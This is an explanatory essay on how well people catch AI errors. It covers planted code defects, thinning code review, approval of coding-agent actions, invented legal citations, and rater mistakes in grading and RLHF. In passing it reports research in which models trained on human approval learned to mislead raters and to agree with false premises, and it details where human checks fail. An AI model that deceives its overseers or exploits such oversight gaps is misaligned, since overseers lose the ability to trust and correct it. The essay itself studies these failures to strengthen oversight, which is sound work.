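Workplace records can show whether a reviewer left a comment, and they include some errors found later, but they rarely show how many errors went unnoticed. Experiments can measure this by planting errors for reviewers to find. Both kinds of evidence exist for programming.

### Silent defects in code

*Looks Fine to Me*, the source of the class-scheduling example, began with interviews of 12 regular users of generative AI. Several checked less when a task mattered little or time was short, and one stopped looking closely once the system seemed to be doing a good job. Some did this knowingly, and one called it a "discipline problem". Another said that when busy they might not notice they had stopped evaluating. Interviewees can only report lapses they noticed at some point.

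The researchers then ran an experiment with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used an AI coding agent to complete six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent defect and one that failed visibly. Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in their work, and the code with the silent defect passed these checks. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

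Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In one task, the agent's code added up members' bills but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example in the instructions might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero. The researchers traced how far each participant got in checking.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
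|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but one unrelated to the defect | 5 |
| Produced output that showed the defect, but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence of the defect. Only four people who failed had recognised the problem, and they seem to have tried to repair it. So participants failed because they didn't notice the defects, and there is little sign that they had a lenient acceptance threshold. The experiment could hardly have shown tolerance of familiar errors, though, because each task had a different defect.

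In 34 of the 43 failures, participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5, perhaps because nearly every participant did some checking beyond what the task required. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they fixed the defect and 3.49 when they didn't. They also spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though part of that difference must be the time the repair took.

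More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results fit the earlier finding that expertise helps when it includes the specific knowledge an error contradicts. Someone who knows how to delegate work to an agent may still not know how refunds should affect a bill.

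The defects also varied greatly in difficulty. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund error, but only one of 12 fixed the class-scheduling error. The 39% is therefore an average over six particular defects and can't be used to estimate the share of errors programmers catch at work. The paper also doesn't report how often people wrongly changed correct code, so we can't calculate their sensitivity.

### After a failure comes to light

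Participants fixed 51% of the silent defects in the second round, up from 28% in the first. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions performed. About as many people made extra checks as before, but more of them recognised the defect. One participant said that failing a task they had felt sure about made them think the questions might contain a trap. Practice may also have helped. People got better at checking over the session, whereas the studies of long watches and repeated warnings would suggest a decline. Programmers at work don't normally get such regular feedback on their silent defects.

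A visible failure may also make people more careful for a while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came in the task right after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The researchers suggest that the failure prompted closer checking and that one success was enough to end it.

That explanation doesn't fit all the results. Participants who met the silent defect before that round's visible failure fixed it 39% of the time. If the extra care had worn off, the rate after an intervening success should have returned to about that level, but it fell to 9%. Only six people had an intervening success, so chance or differences between the tasks could explain much of the drop. The researchers still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty, but they describe the result as suggestive.

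### Twice as many changes to review

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the work of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured productivity in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code.

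| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who left a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19% | 84% |

Developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests. In the researchers' main estimate, AI use accounted for growth of about 1.5 times, though some of their other methods gave smaller figures. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew by only 50%.

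For every 100 pull requests the company used to handle, it now handled 310. By rough calculation, the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 compared with 39, but they could not keep up with the growth. Both before and after, a person approved roughly half of all pull requests without commenting, though some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading.

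The share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly, although thinner review might be expected to let more bad code through. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature.

These figures are compatible with sound code, but they are also compatible with missed defects, because developers only revert a change after somebody notices a problem:

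share reverted = share merged with a serious defect × chance that someone notices and reverts it

The revert rate can stay the same while the share of defective changes doubles. Suppose 4% of merged changes have a serious defect and developers notice and revert half of the defective ones, for a revert rate of 2%. If the share of defective changes rises to 8% and developers notice and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 2%. People who no longer read the code closely may well notice fewer defects. Developers can also repair a defect in a later change without reverting the original, and some defects cause trouble only after months.

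The merge rate is just as hard to interpret because it depends on both code quality and the reviewers' threshold. If the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient, the rate could stay the same. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although the share of pull requests that were not merged rose from 9% to 15%. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they can't rule out hidden harm.

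Reviewers showed little sign of trusting AI-written code more than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusted for size, those with an AI label were about as likely to get a human review as those without one. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review. The shortage of reviewers seems to explain the reduced checking better than greater trust in AI does, though the label may also have marked different kinds of work.

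*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run large AI projects. Pull requests with traceable AI use were typically less likely to have a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for these pull requests and to 46% for the others. Part of that fall could be due to longer pull requests, since the same number of comments on a longer pull request means fewer per line.

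*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found the opposite trend. The share of AI agents' pull requests that projects merged without review fell from over 50% to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. Projects were also more likely to skip review for an agent's tests than for its bug fixes, which suggests they were considering the risk. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that human work took longer to merge on average than that of any of the five agents studied, but that four of the agents attracted more comments than people did. *On Autopilot?* (2026), by contrast, found that most pull requests people had made with AI received no explicit review before developers closed them.

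The projects and definitions of AI use differ too much for these studies to establish one trend. The studies also count reviews and comments, which are signs of checking effort but don't measure how many defects the reviewers missed.

### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents can also run commands, delete files and send data elsewhere, so a user may have to judge an action before it happens. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve individual actions by default, though they could let it proceed on its own and interrupt it. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default with an automatic check for new sessions on several of its plans. The figures that follow predate that change.

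Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5% for new users.

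Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but have changed how they do it. The Decoder, a technology news site, was more skeptical, reporting that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The two measures are hard to compare because users who are asked to approve each step can refuse a bad one instead of interrupting, and Anthropic's count of interruptions leaves out those refusals. Not every interruption means the user caught an error, either. In a sample that Anthropic classified, users stepped in to supply missing context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time.

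The comparison also can't show that experience changed users' behavior. Users who disliked the agent may have quit before their 750th session, and some new users may not yet have found the setting that turns approvals off.

When Claude Code asks for permission, people nearly always approve. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the approval rate at 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97%. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex, but the rate alone can't establish this. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, someone who refuses every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of all commands.

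Users are much pickier about plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presented for approval. This suggests that the same people don't accept everything, but a user may reject a plan for reasons other than an error, such as preferring a different approach.

A test with a known error gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what the testers believed was a coding study. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

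Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. Habituation would produce this pattern. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people. Unless the researchers assigned the command's position at random, the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest.

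Testers also worked in a study environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than someone using the agent on a real project. And Anthropic had an interest in showing that people approve carelessly, because it was replacing most approval requests with an automatic check when it published the results. Still, the test measures how often people miss one kind of serious error, which the 97% approval rate doesn't.

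### Citations that nobody looked up

A programmer may need to think of an unusual test to expose a defect that causes no visible error, but a lawyer can usually find out whether a court case exists by searching for it. When an invented case gets into a court filing, the most likely reason is that nobody searched for it.

In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce dispute, the Georgia Court of Appeals threw out a trial court's order that relied on two cases that did not exist. The husband's lawyer had apparently drafted the order, and the trial judge had signed it. After the wife objected on appeal, the lawyer filed a brief with eleven more citations that were invented or irrelevant, and the court fined the lawyer $2,500. The appeals court could only speculate that AI had produced the citations.

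Two checks failed in a row. The judge may have assumed that the lawyer had read the cases she cited, as the Linux maintainer assumed his colleague had written the code. A second reader adds little protection if each reader relies on the other to catch errors.

Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, collects decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 129 cases in May 2025, according to The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content*. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that analyses the database's records.

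A total about 17 times larger doesn't mean that lawyers had become 17 times more careless. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives a simple model of what an institution can see. Suppose it receives V outputs, each has an error with probability p, and someone detects an error with probability r. Then

errors detected = V × p × r

errors missed = V × p × (1 − r)

The number of detected cases rises if more people use AI, if AI makes more errors, or if courts and opponents get better at finding those errors. It may also be rising because more judges now mention the errors in their decisions. If courts had caught half of all such filings, another 2,184 would have gone unnoticed, and if they had caught one in ten, almost 20,000 would have. The database doesn't show which is closer, and it is not presented as a complete record of false citations.

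Lawyers can't avoid hallucinations just by choosing specialised software. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. An answer may also cite a real case for something the case doesn't say. A search for the title wouldn't reveal that error, so the lawyer would have to read the decision.

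Academic reviewers miss invented sources too. Naito reports that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and USENIX Security, a computer-security conference, had at least two references that were probably invented. This figure comes closer to measuring unnoticed errors than the court database does, because the papers had already passed review. But it covers only accepted papers, so it can't show how many invented references reviewers caught.

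### Invented quotations in print

Even writers who know a lot about AI may fail to check its output. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* reports that the New York Times found several invented or misattributed quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a 2026 book about how AI reshapes reality. Earlier that year, the AI reporter Benj Edwards lost his job after publishing AI-invented quotations in a story about an AI agent that had gone rogue.

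A quotation is fairly easy to check against a recording or a published source, or by asking the person quoted. An editor who can do none of these has to judge whether the words sound like that person. Language models are good at producing quotations that do, so plausibility is a weak test here, as it was for the film questions.

Both cases became known because someone examined the text after publication. A book about truth and a story about a rogue AI probably attract more scrutiny than most texts, so these cases aren't evidence that people who write about AI make such errors especially often. Two cases are also too few to estimate how many invented quotations remain in other books.

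### When nobody has to answer for the check

*The silent threat of AI complacency* (Wright, 2026) describes six experiments by Khanh Bao Quang Le and Werner Kunz, with more than 1,300 participants in total, on why service employees fail to check AI output even when it contains errors. Le and Kunz identified a lack of accountability for monitoring as the main cause. People were more likely to accept the AI's output when it was unclear who was responsible for checking it.

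The problem was worse when the work was mentally demanding or people had several things to do at once. This agrees with the flight-simulator experiments, in which operators missed failures when they had other tasks. The problem was also worse in teams whose members depended on one another, where people assumed someone else would catch the error.

Accountability fits the rule for when a check is worth the time, since a worker has little reason to check if a missed error would hurt only other people. If she expects a manager to ask why she approved the output, a missed error would hurt her too, so she would check more even if her opinion of the AI stayed the same.

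On this account, an employee who neglects to check may not be complacent in the sense used earlier, because she needn't believe the system is reliable. Le and Kunz use "AI complacency" for the neglect itself, whatever the person believes. They also say employees can fall into a routine of not checking over time. Six experiments can show that responsibility affects checking, but researchers would need to observe the same workers for months to see that routine form.

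Unchecked use of AI appears to be common. Wright cites research by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which two in three respondents reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. Respondents could have been thinking of anything from a birthday message to a financial report, and skipping the check is reasonable for a birthday message. They could also report only the mistakes they knew about.

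### Judges who went back to their old habits

Megan Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, found that judges in Kentucky did not follow an algorithm's risk score more and more over years of using it, which suggests that use alone does not make people more deferential. Her study covers more than a million criminal cases. A law passed in 2011 required judges to consider the score when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested for another crime. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the law made release without money bail the default, but judges could depart from it.

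Judges changed how they set bail soon after the law took effect, but much of that change disappeared over the following years as they returned to their earlier habits. Releases before trial increased only slightly, and missed court dates and crimes by released defendants also increased.

Kentucky judges differed from most chatbot users in ways that may explain why they returned to their old habits. They had made bail decisions for years and had firm views about what a dangerous defendant looked like, which can lead people to give an algorithm too little weight, as happened with the radiologists. They were also likely to hear, perhaps from a newspaper, when someone they released committed a crime, but they never found out when someone they detained would have stayed out of trouble. Nearly all the score's mistakes that they saw would therefore be cases where it favoured release. Stevenson's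 data can show the return to old habits, but not whether firm views or one-sided feedback caused it.

We also can't tell from the drift back whether judges got better at spotting the tool's errors. A risk score is a probability, so a defendant with a 10% risk missing a court date doesn't prove the score wrong. Nobody learns what detained defendants would have done if released. The number of times judges departed from the score could be the same whether they overruled it in just the cases where it was mistaken or in cases where it was right.

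## When human verdicts are used to grade and train AI

AI developers also have to interpret how often people overrule a system, because they treat reviewers' verdicts on its outputs as measurements. If reviewers accept 92 of 100 answers, a company may report 92% accuracy. It may average ratings out of five into a quality score and use it to decide which version to release. Raters may also choose between two answers to the same question, and developers then train models on those choices.

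All these numbers depend on the raters as well as the system. If reviewers start missing more errors, the accuracy score goes up even though the outputs are no better.

### What a falling rejection rate can mean

Suppose a system gets a share p of its outputs wrong. Reviewers catch a share h of the wrong outputs and mistakenly reject a share f of the correct ones. The share of all outputs they reject is then

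q = p × h + (1 − p) × f

If 10% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those and mistakenly reject 5% of the correct ones, they reject 6% + 4.5% = 10.5% of all outputs. If their catch rate then falls to 30%, they reject only 3% + 4.5% = 7.5%. The reported accuracy rises from 89.5% to 92.5%, while the number of errors that get through rises from 40 to 70 per 1,000 outputs.

Other changes would lower the rejection rate by the same amount.

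| What changed | True error rate (p) | Catch rate (h) | False-alarm rate (f) | Rejection rate (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 60% | 5% | 10.5% |
| Reviewers miss more errors | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Reviewers raise fewer false alarms | 10% | 60% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| The system improves | 4.5% | 60% | 5% | 7.5% |

Solving the equation for p gives the true error rate:

p = (q − f) / (h − f)

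A manager who sees 7.5% and still assumes a catch rate of 60% will calculate an error rate of 4.5% and conclude that the system makes less than half as many errors as before. With the correct catch rate of 30%, she would calculate an error rate of 10%.

She can't work out h and f from the ordinary verdicts, which give her only q. She also needs reviewers to judge some items already known to be right and some known to be wrong, mixed in with the others. She has to keep measuring, since a catch rate from January may no longer hold in June.

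Even then, the estimate can be rough. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 known errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, which puts p between about 7% and 16%. The closer h and f are, the more a small measurement error matters. If they are equal, reviewers reject the same share of outputs however bad the system is, and no correction is possible. The known errors also have to be about as hard to spot as the real ones. In the programming experiment, most people fixed the refund error but almost nobody fixed the class-scheduling error, so a test using only refund errors would have greatly overstated their catch rate. Planting many errors could also raise the catch rate, since people miss more targets when targets are rare.

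Scores can also change when a developer changes whose verdicts it counts. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues analysed two datasets of human ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). When they left out the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by over 13 points on a 100-point scale. The remaining raters weren't necessarily right, because people can be consistently wrong.

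### Raters with an AI assistant

Developers increasingly give raters an AI assistant, which can change both h and f. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, using 3,957 questions with reference answers from eight datasets. The questions included whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's message was deceptive, and which of two chatbot replies a user had preferred. Others covered cultural facts and reasoning puzzles.

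The researchers recruited 416 raters online. Three people answered each question without help, three with one kind of assistance and three with another, for a total of 35,613 judgments. They took the most common answer in each group of three as that committee's answer. They also had Claude Sonnet and Gemini answer the questions alone, to see whether people were right where the models were wrong.

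The first kind of assistance, Top-N, showed raters up to three candidate answers from Sonnet with a short reason for each. The candidates appeared in random order, and raters did not see how confident the model was. In the second kind, iterative subtask delegation, Gemini divided the question into smaller ones. It filled in the answers it was confident about, which the rater could edit, and left the rest to the rater. It then either divided the unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

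| Assistance | Committee accuracy, all questions | Accuracy where the model alone was wrong | Change in accuracy where the model alone was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate answers (Sonnet) | 62.5% → 61.7% | 36.7% → 20.6% | +7.3 points |
| Subtasks (Gemini) | 62.5% → 64.5% | 36.2% → 21.8% | +11.5 points |

Showing committees candidate answers hardly changed their overall accuracy because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Sonnet alone was wrong on about 347 of every 1,000 questions. Committees without help got 127 of those right, and committees that saw candidate answers got about 71 right. The committees that saw candidate answers made up for most of that loss by getting about 48 more of the other questions right, where Sonnet was also right.

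Suppose a company used these committees to grade Sonnet and counted every disagreement as an error by the model. If every question had only two possible answers, committees without help would catch 37% of Sonnet's errors and wrongly reject 24% of its correct answers, rejecting 28% of its answers overall. Committees given candidate answers would catch 21% of the errors and wrongly reject 16% of the correct answers, rejecting 18% overall. Sonnet would seem to have improved a great deal, although its true error rate was 35% throughout. Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the real rates of disagreement would be higher, but a company that introduced such an assistant could still mistake a lower rejection rate for a better model.

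Seeing several candidates did little to help raters reject a wrong one. When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another was right, raters who picked one of the candidates chose the right one only 11% of the time in the questions about deception and 16% in those about preferred replies. The subtasks also left raters less to do than the design intended. In the questions about cultural facts, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the subtask answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

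In one question, a user asked about the harmful effects of music on hormones, and one of two nearly identical replies ended by mentioning a movie the user had watched. All three unassisted raters chose that reply, as the original user had. Sonnet's reasons described the mention as out of place, and Gemini's subtasks treated it as an error. All six assisted raters chose the other reply. Neither the raters nor the models could see the earlier conversation, which may have mentioned the movie, so the assistants gave raters a persuasive argument made without that context.

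The effects of candidate answers and subtasks varied widely between datasets. Both kinds of assistance raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias, but candidate answers lowered it by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions. On detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose. This trade-off is worrying for safety testing because approving an unsafe plan usually does more harm than refusing a safe one.

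The study can't establish that assistance caused these differences. Shi and colleagues collected the three sets of ratings in separate studies and have no record of assigning people at random. They sorted the questions using model answers that were not the advice raters saw, and on two datasets the models could search the web when answering alone but not when assisting. Still, under both kinds of assistance, accuracy fell where the model was wrong and rose where it was right, as it would if people were following the AI more.

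The researchers also found that how they counted votes could distort the comparison. On one dataset, committees without help had about seven members per question, because older ratings were mixed in, while those with help had about three. Larger committees vote more accurately. If each member is right 70% of the time on a two-option question and their errors are unrelated, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of seven 87%. This imbalance reversed the apparent effect of assistance until the researchers removed the older ratings. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the answers people gave without help because of how they had typed them, but almost none of the answers from raters who worked with subtasks.

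People and models often made different mistakes. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided committees could have reached 78.0% accuracy, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But the automatic methods tested for making that choice did slightly worse, on average, than always using the better of the two.

### Standards that change during grading

The value of p depends on what counts as an error, and people's criteria can change while they grade. The discussion so far has avoided this problem by treating each output as either right or wrong. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, coined the term "criteria drift" after watching nine people who build software with language models. The participants graded a model's outputs as "good" or "bad", and a tool wrote automatic tests for the outputs and chose those that best matched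 the participants' grades. The model's task was to pick out up to three well-known people or other entities from each of 100 tweets.

Two of the nine participants began by rejecting any output in which the model picked out something other than a proper noun. After seeing that the number of proper nouns varied between outputs, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Five participants, including these two, wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. Several went back and changed earlier grades.

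Changing criteria while grading can be legitimate learning. People who write criteria in advance have to guess what the outputs will look like, and one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Another, who graded some outputs before setting any criteria, found rules that were missing from the instructions to the model. Shankar and colleagues point out that teachers often revise their rubrics as they see more students' work, and that courts keep refining their standards as new cases arrive. Graders who keep to a poor rule for consistency can also end up giving grades they disagree with. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't think was bad, just to match their earlier grades.

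When a reviewer changes the rule for accepting outputs, grades from before and after the change are hard to compare. Suppose each of 100 outputs names three entities. All three are proper nouns in 70 outputs, only two are in 20, and at most one is in 10. A reviewer who requires all three to be proper nouns rejects 30 outputs, and one who requires at least two rejects 10. If the reviewer switched from the first rule to the second between two versions of the system, the second version would seem to make two-thirds fewer errors even if its outputs were identical.

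A reviewer who loosens a grading rule to fit what the model usually produces may no longer be able to criticise the model's usual mistakes. Her grades alone won't show whether she realised the old rule was too strict or just got tired of rejecting so many outputs. Knowing whether she would accept the same flaw from a different system or a colleague would help distinguish the two.

The study is one of the few in which researchers saw people relax a standard after repeatedly seeing a model break it. But only two of its nine participants clearly did so, each had at most 40 minutes with the tool, and nobody had established which grades were correct. The study shows that people can quickly loosen or tighten their criteria, but it doesn't show that they usually loosen them.

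Items with known answers don't solve this problem, because their labels also depend on a standard. If reviewers have good reason to accept "most" instead of "all", someone has to relabel the known items before using them to measure h and f. Reviewers then have to regrade both sets of outputs under the new rule to compare two versions of a system fairly.

### Preferences as training data

A misleading score may lead a company to release the wrong version. When developers train on human verdicts, the raters' mistakes can also change how the model behaves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers use their choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. They then train the main model to produce answers with higher scores. The usual method assumes that

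chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reward model that scores answer A 2.2 points above answer B predicts that raters will prefer A 90% of the time. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the model will give those answers higher scores even when they are wrong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that training an AI with such a reward model can make it more likely to agree with false premises.

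Random mistakes by raters can give the main model a much weaker signal to learn from. If raters prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time and a fifth of all choices get reversed, A will win 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of comparisons. The reward model still ranks A first, so a test of whether it picks the preferred answer may not detect the problem. But the difference between its scores for A and B falls from 2.2 to about 1.0.

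Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, found this pattern when he reversed some of the labels in a public dataset of preferences. Reversing 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. Halving the average difference in scores required reversing between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model. When he reversed half of the labels, choosing the highest-scoring of up to 64 answers was no better than choosing at random, but the scores kept rising as the number of answers grew. A developer who looked only at those scores would have thought the method was working. Wu could detect the damage by comparing several trained models or using data known to be clean, which developers don't usually have.

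Reversals did far more harm among the 30% of pairs closest in quality than among the 30% with the clearest difference. That matters because raters are presumably least reliable on close pairs.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold their preferences. Fifty participants chose between pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per participant, the page asking for an explanation showed the rejected answer as if it were the chosen one. Participants did not object in 91% of these cases, and some praised details that appeared only in the answer they had rejected.

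The result suggests that a written justification is weak evidence that a rater considered the choice carefully, because people could write one for either answer. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since people had made their choice before the swap and nobody switches answers on raters in ordinary work. Some participants may also have noticed the swap without objecting, as 40% showed some sign of awareness.

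A model that learns to win approval may learn to make errors that people overlook. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) found that people approved models' answers more often after the models were trained on signals meant to reflect human approval. People also misjudged the answers more often, and the answers were hardly more accurate.

Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in normal training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code behind the results. In the task of answering questions about long stories, the software had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to find the right answer. The reward model did not see the stories at all. Under these conditions, the model had little chance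 of learning to answer correctly but could still learn to sound correct.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for one of the three set-ups with the full stories, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little beyond guessing, so the missing text seems to explain much of the original failure to improve. They still accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. They did not repeat the part of the study in which people judged the answers, so it is unknown whether people would also make more mistakes about a model trained with the full stories.

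## What keeps human oversight working

A company can try to make people better at catching AI errors by having them decide before they see the AI's answer, warning them about errors, testing them with planted errors, training them on failures, or making the evidence easier to check. It can also ask them to check fewer outputs more closely. These measures affect different parts of the check, such as how long people look or how readily they object.

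### Thinking before accepting

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think about a decision before they accept a suggestion. In medicine, checklists and pauses before a diagnosis do this. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and chose the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a replacement for it from lists of about ten options. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the pictures.

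In the plain versions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. In the forcing versions, people either answered first and could revise after seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. Another version had no AI.

| Identifying the ingredient with the most carbohydrate | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
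| Right choice, all pictures | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of right choices when the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those pictures. Across all pictures, forcing made no reliable difference. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with plain explanations and 67% with forcing, so people probably also rejected a few more good suggestions with forcing.

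If any departure from the AI's choice counts as flagging it, sensitivity (d') rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 with forcing, and the bias against flagging (c) falls from about 0.5 to 0.2. Forcing seems to have made people more willing to reject suggestions and somewhat better at telling which ones to reject. The estimates are rough, partly because some people with the button may never have looked at the suggestion.

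People found the forcing versions more complex. Buçinca and colleagues also report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But the average rating for wanting to use the system was 3.62 out of 5 with forcing and 3.78 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A clearer pattern was that people who did better when the AI was wrong liked and trusted it less. They may have liked it less because they had noticed its errors, which would not be a drawback of forcing.

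Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy difficult thinking went from 2% to 11% correct on the whole task, including the replacement. Other people went from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. Both groups improved by a similar amount at finding the ingredient alone.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested forcing questions on longer texts. They had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some answered "what if" questions about changing a step, some answered both, and some answered neither. Those asked only about assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those asked only "what if" questions, but neither group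 differed reliably from people who got no questions. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful.

Ghosh and colleagues recommend the questions about assumptions, but in their adjusted analysis, people who answered these questions had less than half the odds of giving accurate feedback that people who got no questions had. The raw results show the opposite. They rank the four groups in exactly the reverse order, and they show people doing worse on the tasks with errors, while the adjusted analysis shows them doing better. This would happen if the adjusted model had mistakenly predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback, in which case the questions did help. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the experiment is weak evidence either way.

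Deciding first also failed to protect the physicians in the heart-sound trial, who often gave up correct judgments after seeing the AI's advice.

### Warning people about errors

A warning takes less of people's time than a forcing step, but in the email experiment, preparing people for errors changed how they felt about the assistant more than how well they worked with it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested whether warnings help people reject wrong advice. In the first of its three experiments, 175 students classified 60 pictures of fictitious tissue as diseased or not, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. An AI's recommendation appeared above each picture. It was wrong for all ten pictures with 40% dark cells and right for the other 50. Beforehand, some students read that 20% of the recommendations were wrong, some read that 80%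 were correct, and the rest read nothing about accuracy.

Students who had read nothing about accuracy made more errors on the last five of the ten pictures than on the first five. Those who had read that 20% were wrong stayed cautious and made fewer errors than the uninformed students on the last five. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error is better than emphasising the accuracy, but the difference between those two groups could easily be due to chance.

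The uninformed students may have become tolerant of a familiar error. The AI repeated one kind of mistake, and they followed it more often as it recurred. They seem to have known that the AI made mistakes, since they later estimated its error rate at 22% (the true rate was 17%). Their errors fell again once the AI was gone, so they had not forgotten how to classify the pictures. But the 50 correct recommendations may instead have raised their trust in the AI, and the error rates don't show whether they recognised the repeated mistake when they followed it.

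In the third experiment, a general warning gave some protection, but people who used the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. Warnings may therefore reduce the harm from a biased system without making it worth using.

### Planting known errors

At many airports, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The screeners who inspect the images then get feedback on whether they caught it. Seeing threats more often should make screeners readier to raise an alarm, and the airport can measure their catch rate, which it can't do from ordinary work. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum catch rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

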